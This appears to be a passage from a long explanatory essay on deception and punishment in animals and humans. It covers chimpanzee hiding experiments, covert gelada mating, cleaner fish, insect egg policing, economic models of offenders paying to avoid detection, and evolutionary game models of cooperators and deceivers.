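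Species also differ in their opportunities to deceive. In the first catalogue, chimpanzees showed nine of the 13 kinds of deception and gorillas only two. Chimpanzee groups are fluid, whereas gorillas live in stable families, where deception may be harder to get away with. Gorillas might be just as capable of deceit but have less use for it.

### Learning to be sneaky

Many of these tricks may be learned deception, which requires no intention to deceive. In a commentary published with *Tactical deception in primates*, the sociologist John Baldwin suggested that such learning could start by accident. The juvenile baboon may once have screamed in real fear and found itself alone with the food. Baldwin thought punishment could also teach deception. An animal that suffers after revealing itself or showing off its food becomes less showy, and harsh punishment might quickly teach it to be quieter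 and more secretive.

Byrne now accepts that learning explains most of the records. Only certain individuals deceive, and the tricks vary within a species, so he thinks it unlikely that animals inherit them. To deceive, an animal needs detailed knowledge of its companions and the ability to learn a new tactic after very few attempts. If he is right, natural selection may have favoured quick learners, some of which then discovered deceit for themselves.

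### Did food or company enlarge the brain?

Later studies have challenged the broader claim that social life made primates intelligent. In 1992, Dunbar found that primates in larger groups have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain, and that the amount of fruit they eat makes no difference. This evidence once convinced Alex DeCasien, as she describes in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*. She then tested the idea again with Scott Williams and James Higham, using more than 140 species, over three times as many as earlier studies. Their 2017 paper, *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, controlled for body size and for how closely the species are related. It found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, and that none of several measures of social life predicted brain size. The same year, Powell and colleagues also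 questioned the link with group size. Fedorova and colleagues compared 61 species of woodpecker and found that those living in groups had relatively smaller brains than solitary ones.

Byrne's main reply is that brain size relative to body size is the wrong measure. Brains use a lot of energy, so relative size indicates how much of an animal's energy goes to its brain. What a brain can do probably depends more on its total number of neurons and the connections between them. Suppose that two species would be expected to have brains of 50 and 300 grams, and that each has a brain 20 per cent larger than expected. They get the same score for relative size, but one has 10 extra grams and the other has 60. Byrne says that studies using absolute brain size have regularly found that it correlates with group size in primates, although he acknowledges that Powell and colleagues disagree.

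The choice of measure matters. Deaner et al. (2000), in *Comparative tests of primate cognition*, listed earlier studies by what they had measured. Those that supported a social explanation had measured the neocortex, while most of those that supported a foraging explanation had measured the whole brain. Ashton and colleagues (2018) avoided the problem by testing the learning ability of wild Australian magpies directly. Birds from larger groups did better, and the better learners reproduced more successfully.

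Byrne notes that great apes seem to understand other individuals better than monkeys do, yet several monkey species live in larger groups than any ape. Apes stand out instead for their skill with tools and with foods that are hard to process. He concludes that social life cannot fully explain intelligence, though it may still be part of the explanation. His argument does not depend on how brains are measured. DeCasien and her colleagues suggest in TheScienceBreaker that humans may have developed the intelligence needed to obtain meat and seafood first, and complex social skills later.

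This dispute is about why primates evolved large brains, not how they use them. Monkeys whose ancestors evolved bigger brains to find fruit can still use them to deceive each other. DeCasien's findings therefore weaken the claim that deception drove the evolution of primate intelligence, but not the claim that more intelligent primates deceive more often.

### Hiding from a human competitor

Experiments can rule out some explanations that field stories leave open. In one of the first, in 1979, Woodruff and Premack trained four chimpanzees to show people where food was hidden, then introduced a masked experimenter who kept whatever he found. Only two of the four learned to withhold the information from him, and they needed dozens of trials.

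Hare, Call and Tomasello (2006), in *Chimpanzees deceive a human competitor by hiding*, tested eight chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo on a more natural problem, a contest over food. A man sat in a transparent booth with a piece of banana on either side of him, and a chimpanzee sat opposite, drinking juice from a tube. At first he let it take both pieces. Then he began pulling the food away whenever the chimpanzee came for it. After 13 trials on average, seven of the eight began giving up in most trials.

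The experimenters then gave the chimpanzees ways to approach the food unseen. They ran ten trials of each of six arrangements, in which one piece of food was harder for the man to watch than the other. The table shows how often the chimpanzees went for the harder-to-watch piece, counting only trials in which they approached. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent.

| Which food was harder to watch? | Average share of approaches |
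|---|---|
| The food behind the man's back (first test) | 81% |
| The food his chest faced, while he looked at the other piece | 67% |
| The food behind his back (second test) | 79% |
| The food behind an opaque barrier instead of a clear one | 71% |
| The food behind two opaque barriers, with the other side open | 80% |
| The food behind a solid barrier instead of a split one that left the chimpanzee visible | 77% |

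The preference was statistically significant in every case except the fourth, where two chimpanzees obscured the result by avoiding the opaque barrier even when the man had left the room. Overall, seven of the eight chimpanzees hid more often than chance. The exception was Robert, the only adult male, who hid at first but then switched to displaying or begging in full view.

The chimpanzees apparently did not learn hiding from the tests themselves, since they tended to hide on their first attempt and did not improve with practice. In three of the six arrangements, the man removed the food whichever side they chose, yet they kept choosing the hidden side. They also showed no preference for the larger of two barriers when neither blocked his view, so they weren't just attracted to big objects.

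Some of them also took detours, walking one to three metres away from the food and then coming back to it out of the man's sight. They did this in about 15 per cent of trials in the tests where it could help, and never after he had left the room. Hare and colleagues suggest that the chimpanzees may have been trying to conceal that they were hiding.

Melis, Call and Tomasello (2006), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) conceal visual and auditory information from others*, extended the test to sound. Their chimpanzees could approach either side of a woman's booth unseen, but had to reach through a tunnel to get the food. When one tunnel was clear and the other opaque, they preferred the opaque one. In a second experiment, both tunnels were clear and the woman looked away, but one tunnel made a loud noise when it opened. The chimpanzees preferred the silent one.

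The competitors in both studies were human rivals for food, not enforcers of a rule, and the chimpanzees did nothing that their own group would have regarded as an offence. There is a little evidence that chimpanzees use similar tactics on each other. *Chimpanzee uses manipulative gaze cues to conceal and reveal information* (2017) describes only one pair, a subordinate female who knew where food was hidden and a dominant companion who did not. The subordinate tended to stop walking towards the best food and avoided looking at it. When there was also a less attractive piece, she often paused and looked back and forth between it and her companion, who frequently went to that piece instead.

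### What the chimpanzees understood

These experiments are good evidence that chimpanzees take account of what a competitor can see, which psychologists call level 1 perspective-taking. Human children develop a related skill, knowing that opaque objects block a person's view, by 18 months (Krachun and Call, 2009).

The Leipzig results do not fit one simpler rule that sceptics suspect, which is to go where you cannot see your rival's face. Chimpanzees preferred the solid barrier even though they could also have kept the man's face out of their own sight behind the split one. Other rules might fit better. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, object that critics tend to invent a new rule for each experiment and rarely show that the animals had the experiences needed to learn it. Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees strategically manipulate what others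 can see*, found that chimpanzees left more food covered when they expected a competitor than when they expected someone who would help them get it. A general liking for hidden food would not produce that difference.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett had suggested a subtler alternative in another of the 1988 commentaries. An animal might understand lines of sight only as a fact about space, much as a hunting animal stays downwind of its prey without thinking about what the prey can smell. He thought keeping quiet was even weaker evidence of mind-reading, because an animal only has to notice that others interfere less when it makes no noise. Neither experiment clearly rules out Bennett's explanation.

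To steal a banana unseen, a chimpanzee must keep its rival from knowing what it is doing, but it need not make the rival believe anything false. To test whether chimpanzees understand false belief, an experimenter could let a competitor see food in one box, move the food while she is away, and find out whether the chimpanzee expects her to look in the old place. The hiding experiments did not test this.

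The detours come closest to showing an intent to mislead, since a chimpanzee that walks away might want the man to think it has lost interest. Hare and colleagues could not tell whether the chimpanzees meant to give him this impression or only to keep him from seeing their approach. Byrne wrote in 2018 that researchers were coming to accept some form of mind-reading in great apes. He believes it relies on recognising patterns in others' behaviour and falls short of an adult human's understanding of what others think.

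## When animals are punished, do they reform or hide?

The chimpanzees that hid from a human rival were doing nothing their own group would have punished, so they can't show what punishment does. To learn that, researchers need a species in which animals regularly attack others for a particular act or undo its results. They also need to count the act themselves, including the times the punisher misses it. A few studies of monkeys, fish and insects come close to meeting both requirements. An "offence" here is an act that other animals penalise, whether or not any of them has an idea of a rule.

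### Quiet matings among geladas

Geladas, monkeys of the Ethiopian highlands, live in units of up to a dozen females with one leader male and sometimes a few subordinate males, called followers. The leader tries to keep all the mating to himself. Robin Dunbar could recall only five or six occasions when geladas had been suspiciously quiet, but Aliza le Roux and her colleagues later watched 19 units from 2009 to 2011. They counted 939 matings between leaders and females and 93 between followers and females, according to Live Science's *Gelada Baboons Keep Sexual Infidelity Hush-Hush*.

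The University of Michigan's *Secret rendezvous* explains that a leader and a female usually call loudly as they mate, in a duet that carries more than 30 metres. The open grassland offers nowhere to hide, but illicit pairs called much less often and were more likely to mate when the leader was at least 20 metres away.

Leaders attacked after about a fifth of the illicit matings, rushing at the couple and trying to bite them. The leaders seldom mated with the female afterwards, so the researchers interpret the attacks as punishment rather than competition for her. Most offenders soon mated illicitly again.

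They had good reason to, since about four in five illicit matings brought no attack. Earlier research found that followers father about 17 per cent of a group's offspring, although only 9 per cent of the matings in this study were illicit. The human observers may have missed some of the quiet matings too, or the two figures may come from different units.

Le Roux's study does not show that the attacks taught the geladas to be quiet, because she did not compare them with geladas whose leaders never attacked.

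### Distance instead of screens

Le Roux thinks the illicit couples take account of what the leader can see and hear. Liesbeth Sterck, a behavioural biologist at Utrecht University, told Live Science that the couples might simply have learned to be quiet. Sterck's group had studied how much macaques understand when they mate in secret. *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour* (Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues, 2015) lists six ways a couple might avoid the alpha male. In the simplest, a female visits a male who lives at the edge of the group. The couple could also move further away together, or mate near or behind an object. The most demanding methods are to hide completely while keeping watch, and to reach the hiding place by a detour so that the alpha suspects nothing.

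*Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour* describes an experiment in which researchers gave four captive groups of rhesus and long-tailed macaques screens to hide behind, some with peepholes. They moved most of the screens every day so that the monkeys could not learn that one spot was safe. Of 965 sexual interactions between females and males other than the alpha, only 14 took place near a screen, six on the hidden side and eight in the alpha's view. But both partners moved roughly five metres farther from the alpha before mating.

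The kind of learning John Baldwin described could produce this result. A monkey that suffers fewer attacks at a distance will go further away next time, even if it has no idea what the alpha can see.

Long-tailed macaques took account of a rival's view in an earlier food experiment, so their failure to use the screens is puzzling. Fear of attack probably does not explain the difference. In earlier studies, alphas attacked about half of the rhesus couples they could see and a quarter of the long-tailed ones, while 52 per cent of open attempts to snatch food met with aggression. The difference may arise because a single monkey can hide with a piece of food, whereas a mating couple has to get behind the same screen together. In an older, unpublished experiment, long-tailed macaques hid behind screens at first but then stopped, probably because they realised that wire mesh kept the alpha from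 reaching them.

### Attacked for keeping quiet

Silence helped the geladas avoid attack, but it may provoke attacks among rhesus monkeys, which often call when they find food. In an experiment published in 1992, the psychologist Marc Hauser gave small stashes of food to lone rhesus monkeys on Cayo Santiago, an island near Puerto Rico. Hauser writes in his Discover article *Morals, Apes, and Us* that only half of them called. When other monkeys caught a silent finder, they attacked it more often and more severely than one that had called, regardless of the finder's rank. Hauser also tested 26 males that were moving between groups. None of them called, and no monkey attacked them.

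If this is right, rhesus groups penalise concealment itself, so a finder that others are likely to discover should be safer calling than staying silent. But Hauser did not decide which monkeys called, so the silent ones may have differed in other ways, such as being hungrier and slower to give up the food. The comparison also cannot show whether a monkey called more readily after being attacked.

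Hauser's later record is another reason for caution. Investigators concluded that he had fabricated half the data in a graph in a 2002 paper on tamarins and falsified the coding of monkeys' responses to sounds in two unpublished papers (Harvard Magazine, *Research misconduct by former Harvard professor Marc Hauser reported*, 2012). Harvard Magazine's *FAS Dean Smith Confirms Scientific Misconduct by Marc Hauser* reports the dean's statement that three publications needed correction or retraction. Those publications date from 2002 and 2007, so the findings do not concern the food-call experiment. But that experiment also depended on people scoring what monkeys did, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on it without an independent repetition.

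### Cleaner fish that behave when watched

The best evidence that punishment changes an animal's behaviour comes from cleaner wrasse, fish that eat parasites off larger "client" fish but prefer the clients' mucus. A client that loses mucus often swims away. Cleaners frequently work in pairs, and if the female bites a client and it leaves, the larger male loses his meal too and may chase her.

Raihani, Grutter and Bshary (2010), in *Punishers Benefit From Third-Party Punishment in Fish*, replaced the client fish with an acrylic plate that held fish flake and prawn. Cleaner fish prefer the prawn. The researchers removed the plate as soon as a fish ate prawn, and offered a second plate 60 seconds later. In eight pairs, females chased by the male were less likely to eat prawn from the second plate, and the male got more food. When a partition stopped him from chasing her, the female was just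 as likely to eat prawn again. She lost the plate in both cases, so the chase apparently changed her behaviour.

The experiment covers only the next minute, while the male is still beside the female. *The Neurobiology of Mutualistic Behavior*, a review of research on cleaner fish, notes that females treat clients better when they work with a male than when they work alone. *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see* (McAuliffe, Drayton and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it matters that the male can see the female, by separating 12 pairs with either a clear or an opaque partition. Females ate an average of 4.5 pieces of flake before they took the prawn when the male could see them, and 3.6 when he could not. The difference tended to be larger for females whose partners punished more (a correlation of 0.64).

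This suggests that a strict partner teaches a female to be careful about when she cheats. But the sample was small, and the opaque partition also hid the male from the female, so she may have been reacting to his absence rather than to what he could see.

In a second experiment, the females chose between a plate behind an opaque barrier and one behind a clear barrier. At first they preferred the opaque barrier when the male could watch, but in later trials they switched to the clear one. Males had been punishing them more for feeding behind the opaque barrier, even when the males could see neither plate. McAuliffe and colleagues suspect that the males could tell what the females had done from how they behaved afterwards. If so, the females may have stopped hiding because it got them punished more than feeding in the open did.

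### Eggs that the colony eats

Insects offer the strongest case of policing that reduces an offence. In most species of ants, bees and wasps, workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers or the queen eat many of these eggs, which biologists call policing. This does not hurt the worker that laid the egg, but she gets no offspring from it.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks (*Enforced altruism in insect societies*, 2006) compared nine species of wasp with the honeybee. They measured policing by how much less often workers' eggs survived than queens'. At 98 per cent effectiveness, a worker's egg is 2 per cent as likely to survive as a queen's. They counted offenders by dissecting workers to look for active ovaries, so the count did not depend on what the colony detected. Policing stops when a colony loses its queen, so they also counted laying workers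 in queenless colonies.

| Species | Effectiveness of policing | Laying workers, with queen | Laying workers, without queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wasp | 100% | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Common wasp | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| Honeybee | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| European hornet | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Norwegian wasp | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Median wasp | 92.6% | 5.7% | 11.3% |
| Tree wasp | 92.2% | 9.3% | 14.3% |
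| Saxon wasp | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Red wasp | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| *Polistes chinensis*, a paper wasp | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

Fewer workers lay eggs in species where policing is more effective, even after correcting for how closely the species are related. Losing the queen makes an enormous difference to how many workers lay in honeybees and common wasps but almost none in Norwegian and Saxon wasps, so policing that is less than about 95 per cent effective may deter rather little.

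In colonies with a queen, policing explains workers' restraint better than kinship does, because more workers lay in the species whose workers are more closely related. Workers gain by helping relatives, so closer kinship should reduce laying, but it does so only in queenless colonies. Kinship may also be why most honeybee workers still refrain when nobody is eating their eggs. The rest hold back only while policing continues, so their restraint does not count as virtue.

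Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, worked out how good policing must be before no worker gains by laying. A worker that lays may replace some of the queen's sons with her own, but she does less work, which costs the colony a little of its output. In their model, laying does not pay if

S < q(1 + 4r) / n

S is the survival of a worker's egg relative to a queen's, q is how many male eggs the queen lays for each one a laying worker lays, r is the relatedness between sister workers, and n is the number of workers. The honeybee calculation uses q = 25, r = 0.3 and n = 35,000, which gives S = 0.0016, so policing has to be more than 99.8 per cent effective. For the hornet, with only 400 workers, 97.7 per cent is enough. Policing has to be more effective in a large colony because one worker's labour is a smaller share of the total, so she gives up less by laying.

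Honeybee policing falls slightly short of this threshold, and a few workers lay eggs. Hornet policing is just above it, but 2.8 per cent of hornet workers have active ovaries, so the model is only approximate.

### The price of evasion

A gelada can reduce its risk of punishment by walking 20 metres away and keeping quiet. A honeybee worker can't hide her egg that easily, because it stays in the comb where other bees can inspect it. She has to make it pass for a queen's egg to save it.

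Some Cape honeybees evade policing. In 1990, beekeepers moved this South African subspecies north into the range of another African honeybee. Cape workers can lay female eggs without mating. Honeybee workers usually kill eggs laid by other workers, but Martin, Beekman and Wossler (2002), in *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing*, found that the invaders' eggs escaped this in their hosts' colonies. The parasites all descend from a single worker. They have caused the loss of thousands of colonies a year, according to *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*.

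Cape workers produce several of the chemicals that identify a queen, which may be how their eggs survive. But Pirk, Neumann and Ratnieks found that test colonies of both subspecies removed eggs laid by Cape workers. The invading lineage may be unusually good at mimicry. A worker from this lineage also has less to lose than an ordinary worker, whose laying harms a colony of her own relatives. She is not related to her hosts, and her line can survive their colony's death if her daughters reach another colony. Those daughters are almost copies of her, so they also inherit whatever made her successful.

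Disguising eggs in the same way may be riskier for a common wasp worker. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* links one hormone to both a wasp's fertility and the chemicals that mark a queen's eggs. A worker that disguised her eggs might therefore start to smell like a queen herself and alert her nestmates. Natural selection could eventually separate the hormone's two effects, which would make cheating easier.

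*Altruism in insect societies and beyond* reports that some females of the stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata* cheat by developing into miniature queens in cells meant for workers. These queens are at a disadvantage, making up 86 per cent of the queens that colonies rear but heading only 22 per cent of colonies. Only 0.6 per cent of the females in worker cells develop this way. Workers of two Asian honeybee species escape policing by laying in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen, where workers' eggs are not being eaten.

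## When does hiding pay better than obeying?

A worker honeybee that could disguise her eggs would gain by laying them if the surviving sons added more to her reproductive success than the disguise took away. Economists have studied a similar trade-off in people since the 1960s, though at first they left out concealment.

### The expected penalty

In *Crime and punishment*, Becker (1968) asked how large punishments should be and how much the public should spend on police and courts, which affect the chance of conviction. In the simplest case, an offender who is detected pays a fine F. If the chance of detection is p, the expected penalty is pF. With a 50 per cent chance of detection and a fine of 100, the expected penalty is 50, so anyone who would gain less than 50 from the offence does better to obey. This assumes that people are indifferent to risk.

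A fine of 1,000 with a 5 per cent chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 50, the same as a fine of 100 with a 50 per cent chance. Police are expensive, while raising a fine costs almost nothing, so Becker concluded that large fines and a small chance of detection are the most efficient way to deter people. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, objects that such theories leave out half of law enforcement, namely what offenders do to avoid getting caught.

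Hiding can be a burden. A liar has to check train timetables and sight lines before an investigator does, and visit any witness who might contradict the story. Companies sometimes avoid creating evidence at all. Union Pacific, a railway company facing lawsuits over crossing accidents, told its claims investigators that extensively documenting evidence served "no useful purpose". But people keep records because they forget things, so a firm that writes less down also works less well.

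### Paying to hide

Suppose an offender can spend an amount x on hiding, which lowers the chance of detection to

p · exp(−kx)

The number k measures how well hiding works. If k is 0.1, spending 7 roughly halves the chance of detection, and spending another 7 halves it again. The total cost of the offence is the expected fine plus the spending on hiding:

C = pF · exp(−kx) + x

Friehe and Miceli (2016), in *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates*, use a more general version of this sum. The offender should keep spending until one more unit saves exactly one unit of expected fine. Setting the derivative of C to zero gives

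kpF · exp(−kx) = 1, and therefore x = ln(kpF) / k

At this level of spending, the expected fine is 1/k, which doesn't depend on F. If the fine doubles, the offender spends enough more on hiding to halve the chance of detection. The offender's total cost, (1 + ln(kpF)) / k, still rises with the fine, but only because the offender spends more on hiding.

The table shows three examples in which the chance of detection would be 50 per cent without any hiding.

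| Fine | k | Spending on hiding | Chance of detection | Expected fine | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 16.1 | 10% | 10 | 26.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 39.1 | 1% | 10 | 49.1 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 18.3 | 20% | 20 | 38.3 |

The tenfold fine would have raised the cost of offending from 50 to 500 if offenders couldn't hide, but with hiding the cost less than doubles. The formula for x applies only when kpF is greater than 1, so with k at 0.1 nobody would hide from a fine of 20 or less.

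In a hypothetical group of 100 people whose possible gains from an offence range evenly from 0 to 100, about 74 offend when the fine is 100, and the authorities catch seven. When the fine is 1,000, about 51 offend, and the authorities catch an average of 0.5. The number caught falls by 93 per cent, but offences fall by only 31 per cent. The 23 people who stop are afraid of the fine, and those who continue spend more than twice as much on hiding.

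People also differ in how well they hide. Suppose an offence is worth 40 to each of three people, whose values of k are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. With a fine of 100, their total costs are 38.3, 26.1 and 16.5, so all three offend. With a fine of 1,000, their costs are 84.4, 49.1 and 28.0, so only the third person, who hides best, offends. The heavier fine reduces crime, but the remaining offender is the one the authorities are least likely to catch.

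### Making hiding harder

Halving k, so that hiding works half as well, raises the total cost from 26.1 to 38.3. Doubling either the fine or the initial chance of detection instead would raise it only to 33.0. With k halved, about 62 of the 100 people would offend instead of 74, but the authorities would catch 12 instead of 7. Anyone who judged the policy by the number caught might think it had increased crime.

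Sanchirico recommends this kind of policy. For example, courts can let questioners use private notes but deny them to witnesses, which makes a detailed lie harder to sustain. Prosecutors can offer deals to employees who secretly keep copies of incriminating documents, so that shredding the originals achieves less.

He warns, however, that offenders may respond to an obstacle by trying harder. This happens in the table, where spending on hiding rises from 16.1 to 18.3 when k is halved. To reduce the effort, a policy has to reduce what the next unit of effort achieves, which in this example requires a much lower k. Spending falls to 13.5 when k is 0.03 and to zero when k is 0.02.

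A more obvious solution is to punish the hiding itself, as laws against perjury and obstruction of justice do. Sanchirico accepts that this deters the original offence, because offenders who hide it risk a further penalty. But it also gives anyone who still offends a reason to conceal the cover-up. If the state punishes that too, the offender has a reason to hide that as well, and so on. To deter this, the penalty would have to rise with each layer of concealment, and a court can hardly tell a third-order cover-up from a second-order one.

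Effort spent on hiding is also wasted from society's point of view. For this reason, Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, found that setting fines as high as possible is not always best. Tabbach, in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, points out that hiding is a burden on the offender too, so it may replace a punishment such as prison that costs society even more. In the first row of the table, hiding accounts for 16.1 of the 26.1 that deters people. Tabbach's argument is reasonable if the aim is to deter crime at low expense, but a society that followed it would also have offenders who were more practised at hiding.

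Real offenders surely don't use a formula to decide what to do. In this one, doubling the chance of detection deters people exactly as much as doubling the fine, but Nagin concludes in *Deterrence*, from research on crime, that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. The exact figures also assume that each unit of spending cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. If some risk remained however much the offender spent, a large enough fine would deter almost everyone.

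### Can a heavier fine cause more crime?

In the calculation above, a heavier fine always makes offending less attractive, but each further increase has a smaller effect. Raising the fine by one unit adds 0.1 to the total cost when the fine is 100, but only 0.01 when it is 1,000. In Friehe and Miceli's model, where each person has a single opportunity to offend, crime can increase with the penalty only if the authorities also reduce their own efforts.

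Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, conclude that either heavier punishment or more enforcement can increase crime when offenders are able to hide. This could happen, for example, if a single investment in hiding covers several offences.

A hypothetical smuggler could make three trips, worth 60, 30 and 15. The chance of detection on each trip is 50 per cent, or 5 per cent if he first spends 50 on a secret compartment. With a fine of 40, the expected fine without the compartment is 20 a trip, so he would make two trips and earn 50. With the compartment, he would make all three and earn 49, so he doesn't buy it. If the fine doubles to 80, only the first trip is worth making without the compartment, and he would earn 20. With it, he would make all three and earn 43. The heavier fine makes the compartment worth buying, and once he has it, the third trip is worth making too.

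Nussim and Tabbach find that better legal opportunities, such as training programmes, reduce both crime and hiding. For example, if the smuggler could earn 25 from honest work in the time each trip takes, a fine of 80 would make him give up smuggling entirely. The compartment would no longer pay for itself, because the trips it protects would be worth less to him.

### Cooperators, defectors and deceivers

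The smuggler can change his mind when the fine changes, but individuals in evolutionary models usually have fixed strategies, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. The biologists Luke McNally and Andrew Jackson built such a model in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*. Pairs of individuals meet repeatedly, and each can help the other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b.

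There are three strategies. Conditional cooperators try to help only those who cooperate. Honest defectors never help and don't hide it. Tactical deceivers never help either, but they hide it, for instance by waiting until nobody is watching or lying about what they did. Hiding it lowers their payoff by d.

Conditional cooperators make mistakes. They help an honest defector in a proportion s of their meetings, and deception fools them with probability q. The chance that they help a deceiver is therefore

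m = q + s − qs

If C, H and T are the shares of conditional cooperators, honest defectors and tactical deceivers in the population, the average payoffs are:

- conditional cooperator: (b − c)C − cmT − csH
- honest defector: bsC
- tactical deceiver: bmC − d

In a population made up almost entirely of conditional cooperators, a cooperator earns b − c. A rare deceiver does better, and the strategy spreads, if

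b(q + s − qs) − d > b − c

When b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2, cooperators earn 1.0 from each other and a rare honest defector earns only 0.3, so open defectors cannot invade. If deception works 80 per cent of the time, a deceiver earns 1.26 minus the cost of deception and can invade if that cost is below 0.26. If it works only half the time, a deceiver earns at most 0.9 and cannot invade even if deception has no cost.

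Cooperators' refusal to help known cheats is a mild form of policing. It keeps out defectors who cheat openly, and so makes concealment worth the effort. Defectors would have no need to hide if cooperators helped everyone. McNally and Jackson say that the same logic applies to punishment.

### Why the deceivers don't last

When deceivers can invade, they replace the cooperators completely, which leaves nobody to deceive. Deceivers then gain nothing from deception but still lose d. Honest defectors avoid that loss, so they take over, and cooperation ends. In this case, policing selects for concealment only temporarily.

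Deceivers and cooperators can coexist only if deception becomes less effective as it spreads. This is plausible because cooperators who often meet deceivers may learn to recognise them, much as low-ranking chimpanzees became wary of Puist's false offers of peace. McNally and Jackson represent this by setting q equal to 1 − T, so that deception nearly always works when deceivers are very rare and hardly ever works when they are common. A rare deceiver can then invade a population of cooperators whenever deceiving reduces fitness less than helping does. As deceivers multiply, cooperators detect more of them, and the two strategies can settle into a stable mixture.

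With the same values of b, c and s, the stable share of deceivers is 19 per cent when the cost of deception is 0.3, 32 per cent when it is 0.2, and 50 per cent when it is 0.1. Below about 0.05, there is no stable mixture and cooperation collapses as before. Even a stable mixture leaves everyone worse off. At a cost of 0.2, both strategies earn about 0.56, while cooperators earned 1.0 before the deceivers arrived.

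These results depend on the model having only three strategies. No one in it cooperates regardless of how others behave, so it cannot show whether policing favours virtue over prudence. Individuals in the model also treat a deceiver they have caught no worse than an honest defector. McNally and Jackson suggest that later models could let individuals respond differently to open cheating and attempted deception.

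### The test on 24 primates

If the model is right and deception becomes less effective as it spreads, species that cooperate in more ways should deceive each other more. McNally and Jackson tested this on 24 species, from prosimians to apes. They scored each species from zero to three according to whether it forms coalitions, shares food and helps care for others' young. They took their data on deception from Byrne and Whiten's catalogue of anecdotes and from later reports. Their analysis controlled for how closely the species are related, how much researchers have studied each one, and the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain.

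| Animals included | Effect of cooperation score | Effect of neocortex ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Free-ranging only | 0.96 (standard error 0.34, p-value 0.010) | 0.83 (standard error 0.63, p-value 0.20) |
| Free-ranging and captive | 0.72 (standard error 0.23, p-value 0.005) | −0.04 (standard error 0.43, p-value 0.93) |

The analysis used the logarithm of the deception rate plus one. If this is the natural logarithm, a coefficient of 0.96 means each additional type of cooperation multiplies the rate plus one by about 2.6. The results were similar when McNally and Jackson used neocortex volume instead of the ratio.

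They call this initial support for their hypothesis and not an authoritative test, because the evidence for deception is almost entirely anecdotal. Scoring a type of cooperation as present or absent is also crude, because a species that shares food once a year gets the same score as one that shares it every day.

The catalogue also covers much more than cheating on cooperation. It includes animals that hid food or mated out of sight of a rival, which had no need to look like good partners. Perhaps species that spend more time close together both cooperate and deceive more, without one causing the other. The model makes a more specific prediction, that deception should be more common in forms of cooperation that require a greater sacrifice, but the comparison of 24 species does not test it.

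### Deceivers with neighbours

In McNally and Jackson's model, anyone can meet anyone else. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Costly hide and seek pays*, put the same three strategies on a square grid, where individuals play only with their four nearest neighbours and tend to copy those who do better. Conditional cooperators recognise an open defector with some probability, but never recognise a deceiver who has given up some payoff to look cooperative.

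On the grid, the strategies can replace each other in a cycle. Cooperators spread into areas of open defectors, whom they refuse to help. Deceivers spread among the cooperators. Open defectors then displace the deceivers, because they don't waste anything on a disguise.

When cooperators recognise every open defector and the temptation to cheat is moderate, increasing the payoff loss from deceit at first leads to *more* deceivers. The greater loss initially hurts deceivers, but it hurts open defectors more, because they survive by displacing deceivers. As open defectors become rarer, they displace fewer deceivers. Further increases in the loss reduce deceit only after the open defectors have died out, and deceivers disappear once the loss exceeds about 0.4, on a scale where two cooperators earn 1 each.

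Better detection can also fail to increase cooperation. When Szolnoki and Perc raised the chance of recognising open defectors in one set of simulations, the share of cooperators hardly changed, because deceivers replaced the open defectors. With a stronger temptation to cheat, cooperators sometimes took over the whole population at an intermediate level of detection but not at a higher one.

That result resembles the worry about policing that removes only visible offenders. But it follows from the assumption that no amount of vigilance exposes a deceiver, so it is not an argument against learning to detect deceivers. Szolnoki and Perc note that if cooperators could see through the disguise, maintaining it would only put deceivers at a disadvantage.

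### When lies are cheap

In other models, individuals can lie about their past. Hartvigsen (2026), in *The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model*, simulated players who copy the move each opponent claims to have made last, even though the claim may be false. The tendency to tell the truth could evolve. Mixed populations that began by telling the truth 75 per cent of the time became truthful cooperators, while those that began at 65 per cent became lying defectors. The truthful cooperators ended with an average score of 24 and the liars with 20, yet both outcomes were stable. Lying carried no penalty in these simulations and nobody could check a report, so a group's starting level of honesty determined the result.

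Lies about reputation can be just as destructive. *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) found that when some individuals spread false information, the others no longer agree on who is good or bad, and cooperation collapses.

Hidden cheating may do less harm than open cheating, however, if people copy what they see. Bodnar and Salathé (2013), in *The Social Maintenance of Cooperation through Hypocrisy*, modelled hypocrites who claim to cooperate while acting selfishly. Others who notice a hypocrite's success attribute it to cooperation and copy that behaviour. This could sustain cooperation when habits spread by imitation, but not when behaviour is inherited genetically, because a cheat's offspring inherit its tendency to cheat, whatever it pretends to do.

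There is also a case for harsher penalties when offences are hard to see. In Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, observers sometimes mistake a refusal to help for help. If they make almost no other errors, withholding help from those with a bad reputation sustains cooperation when

ξb > c

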